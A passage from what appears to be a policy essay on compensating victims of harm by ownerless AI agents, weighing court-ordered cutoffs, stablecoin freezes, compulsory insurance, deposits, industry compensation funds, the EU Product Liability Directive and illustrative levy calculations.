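Cutting off an agent can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2014 a federal court let Microsoft take control of 23 web domains belonging to No-IP, a small company that offered free web addresses. Hackers were using some of those addresses to control infected computers. Microsoft meant to block only the hackers, but millions of legitimate addresses stopped working, according to No-IP. The company got its domains back within days, and Microsoft acknowledged that No-IP had not knowingly helped the hackers.

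An ownerless agent may also have honest customers. Suppose one keeps the books for 300 small businesses, and each would lose $20 a day without it. Somebody accuses the agent of also running a fraud that costs strangers $10,000 a day. Shutting it down would cost its customers $6,000 a day in total, so a judge who wanted only to minimise losses would shut it down only if they thought the accusation was at least 60% likely to be true.

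The judge might instead be able to block the agent's payments to new recipients. If this stopped the fraud and cost the customers $500 a day, a 5% chance that the accusation was true would be enough to justify the order. A payment company may be able to carry out an order this narrow, while a host can usually only turn off the whole machine. Stopping the agent in stages would also give its customers time to retrieve their records.

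### Who decides when no owner objects?

No-IP could object because it was a company with lawyers. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks without a court order, after it began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue. A company that handled its donations sued Visa's partner in Iceland and won, but Iceland's Supreme Court did not rule until April 2013. An ownerless agent has nobody to bring such a case, so a mistaken cutoff could last indefinitely.

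Stablecoin issuers already make many of these decisions themselves. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries and freezes addresses at their request, often before any legal proceedings begin. Tether also freezes some addresses without a request, based on its own analysis of transactions. A person whose coins Tether freezes by mistake may therefore have no court hearing at which to object.

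Issuers also make mistakes by doing too little. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that after American authorities identified the Cambodian group Huione as a money launderer in May 2025, one of its wallets moved at least $1.4 billion in Tether's coins over several weeks ending in mid-October.

Circle used to wait for a court order before freezing funds. This protected owners, but Weeks and Kharif note that the order could arrive too late to matter. Circle's customers wanted it to act faster. After a large theft from the crypto exchange Drift, Fortune (2026) reported that users were urging one another to swap Circle's coins for Tether's, and Drift decided to switch too. In November 2026 Tether announced a task force with the blockchain network Tron and the analysis company Chainalysis that would freeze suspected criminal money without waiting for a report. Chae (2026), writing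 in Korean for the news site Wikitree, notes that the task force has no verified results yet, and that Tether says it has frozen more than $7 billion across 73 countries.

If an issuer is too slow to freeze stolen funds, the victims can take their business elsewhere and police can complain. The customers of an agent whose funds are wrongly frozen have much less influence, so competition is likely to push issuers to freeze too much.

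A sensible compromise would let intermediaries act immediately in an emergency but require a judge to review the decision soon afterwards. In American federal courts, emergency orders made without hearing the other side normally expire after 14 days unless a judge extends them. Automatic expiry would work badly here, because an agent could move its money as soon as a freeze ended. It would be safer to keep the freeze in place until a judge has reviewed it.

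Somebody would also have to argue against the freeze. Texas courts appoint a lawyer to defend a missing defendant who has been notified only through a published notice. A court could do the same for an agent's customers and any owner who later appears, and pay the lawyer from the frozen money. This would be too expensive for a wallet holding $500, but reasonable for one holding $114,000.

### Making owners buy insurance

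Even when authorities stop an agent and seize its money, the money rarely covers the damage. In August 2023 American and European authorities took over Qakbot, a network of about 700,000 infected computers, and seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency to return to victims. Investigators had linked the network to about $58 million in ransom payments, so the seized money could repay at most about 15% of what victims had paid.

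Britain has required drivers to carry insurance since the 1930s. The insurer generally has to pay an injured person even if the driver has broken the policy's terms, gone bankrupt or died. A similar rule for agents would help victims whose defendant has no money. Insurers would also have a reason to demand precautions, such as spending limits and an off switch. Chan and colleagues mention that insurers could take responsibility for some of an agent's actions.

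The policy would have to stay in force after its buyer forgot about the agent. In the Minnesota example, the woman's insurance probably lapsed three years before her agent ruined the food. A legislature could require the insurer to tell the host when a policy lapses, and require the host to suspend the agent, so that the agent could run only while it was insured.

Insurers may not want to cover AI agents. They have little data on how often agents cause harm, and a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions that let them leave harm from generative AI out of general business policies. If a legislature made insurance compulsory and nobody sold it, the requirement would effectively ban the agents.

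### Taking a deposit before the agent starts

An owner could instead deposit money with a bank or regulator before starting an agent, as Leibo and colleagues suggest with their version of the Roman fund. The deposit doesn't lapse when the owner dies, and a victim can claim it without finding the owner. It can also discourage owners from abandoning their agents if they get the money back only after showing that the agent has stopped.

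The American oil industry shows what happens when deposits are too small. Companies that drill on federal land must provide a bond to pay for plugging their wells. The minimum bond stayed at $10,000 per lease from 1960 until 2024. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office found that the bonds averaged $2,122 per well, while plugging a well and restoring the land could cost from about $20,000 to $145,000. Companies went bankrupt and left orphaned wells on public and private land, and in 2021 Congress set aside $4.7 billion to deal with them.

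Deposits large enough to cover serious harm would be very expensive. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss. If every owner deposits $500,000, the deposits total $500 million and cost the owners $25 million a year at 5% interest. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. Through insurance, the owners could share that loss for $500 each a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

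Deposits therefore make more sense for small, frequent losses, or as the part of a claim that an owner pays before the insurance begins.

### Funds for hit-and-run drivers and oil spills

Neither insurance nor a deposit helps if the owner ignored the rules. Cars pose the same problem, so every company that sells motor insurance in Britain must belong to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. The companies fund it through their customers' premiums. A victim has to show that a driver was at fault but does not have to find the driver.

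A fund for agents could work similarly. The victim would have to prove that an agent caused the loss and that its owner would have been liable. The second could be hard to prove without knowing who the owner was or what precautions they took. A fund could drop that requirement, but that would give people more protection against ownerless agents than against ordinary ones.

Fraud is a bigger problem. A company that accidentally deleted its own database could blame an ownerless agent, and nobody would be there to dispute the claim. To guard against a similar risk, EU law on motor insurance lets countries refuse compensation for property damage caused by unidentified vehicles, unless the accident also seriously injured someone. A fund for agents with the same exclusion would reject most of its likely claims, because the harm that agents do online is mainly financial. It would need other safeguards,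 such as requiring victims to report the incident promptly, preserve their logs and bear the first part of the loss themselves.

An international fund for oil spills offers another model. Tanker owners must carry insurance, and the fund can pay if the owner and insurer cannot, or if the damage exceeds the owner's liability. It can also pay when nobody knows which ship spilled the oil, if the victim can prove the oil came from a tanker. The money comes from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. These companies are easier to find than tanker owners, just as cloud companies are easier to find than the owners of agents.

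| Scheme | If the owner is dead or bankrupt | If nobody can identify the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Pays if the policy still covers the agent | Pays only if investigators can link the agent to a policy | Insurers may refuse to sell it |
| Deposit | Pays up to the amount of the deposit | Pays only if the agent had a deposit and investigators can find it | Large deposits are expensive and small ones cover little |
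| Industry fund | Pays | Pays if the victim can prove that an agent did the harm | People may make false claims |

### The EU's compensation clause

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive allows such a fund. Under Article 8, member states may use an existing compensation scheme or set up a new one, "preferably not funded by public revenues", for victims who cannot get compensation because nobody is liable under the Directive, or because the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist. The preference against public funding suggests a levy on industry.

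The clause does not require any country to act, and it concerns only damage from defective products. A family whose heating agent burst their pipes after its manufacturer had dissolved would be a good candidate for compensation, but the victims of a criminal who wrote an agent for personal use would not, because the criminal never put a product on the market. A country could include those victims in its own fund under national law rather than the Directive.

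### What a levy might cost

The simplest levy would divide the fund's expected yearly costs equally among registered agents:

levy per agent = (expected yearly losses + running costs) ÷ registered agents

Suppose that each year the fund expects 200 valid claims averaging $50,000 and spends $2 million on running costs. If owners have registered one million agents, a levy of $12 per agent would cover the $12 million total. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how much damage ownerless agents will do.

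The levy depends heavily on how many owners register. If only 100,000 agents were registered and the losses stayed the same, it would rise to $120. Some owners would then stop registering, which would raise the levy again for the rest. A flat charge per agent would also be unfair to someone who ran a hundred tiny agents instead of one large one.

Charging for computing would avoid some of these problems. If cloud companies earned $60 billion a year from running agents (again an illustrative figure), a 0.02% charge would raise the same $12 million. Unregistered agents would pay it whenever they rented a server from a participating company. Agents that ran on stolen computing, as PlugX did, would still pay nothing.

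A faulty update to a popular model could produce 20,000 claims in one year, which at $50,000 each would cost $1 billion. The oil fund caps what it pays for any one spill and bases contributions on the payments it expects to make. A fund for agents could do the same and collect very little until claims appeared, but it would need a line of credit to cover heavy claims in its first year.

### Should careful operators pay for careless ones?

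The main objection to a fund is that it makes careful owners pay for harm caused by people who ignored the rules. The shopkeeper whose agent pays her suppliers would contribute $12 a year to cover harm by an agent that a stranger released without an off switch, and the stranger would contribute nothing.

Without the fund, however, the victim bears the loss, and the victim may have been just as careful and never used an agent. Owners of agents at least benefit from the technology that creates the risk. They also gain if banks and customers become more willing to deal with agents because they know the fund will cover losses.

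The levy could also reward precautions. If half of all registered agents needed a person to renew their permission to run every 90 days, the levy could be $4 for those agents and $20 for the rest, which would keep the average at $12. But such discounts can influence only people who pay the levy, not owners who deliberately avoid registration.

A fund might also make intermediaries less careful, because a host that ignored complaints could expect the fund to compensate the victims. The fund should therefore be able to recover its payments from anyone who turns out to be liable, including the owner if investigators later find them. If a host had ignored a clear warning for a month while an agent did $50,000 of damage, the fund could pay the victim immediately and then sue the host. The fund would be a better plaintiff than most victims, because it would have lawyers and could combine many small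 claims against the same company.
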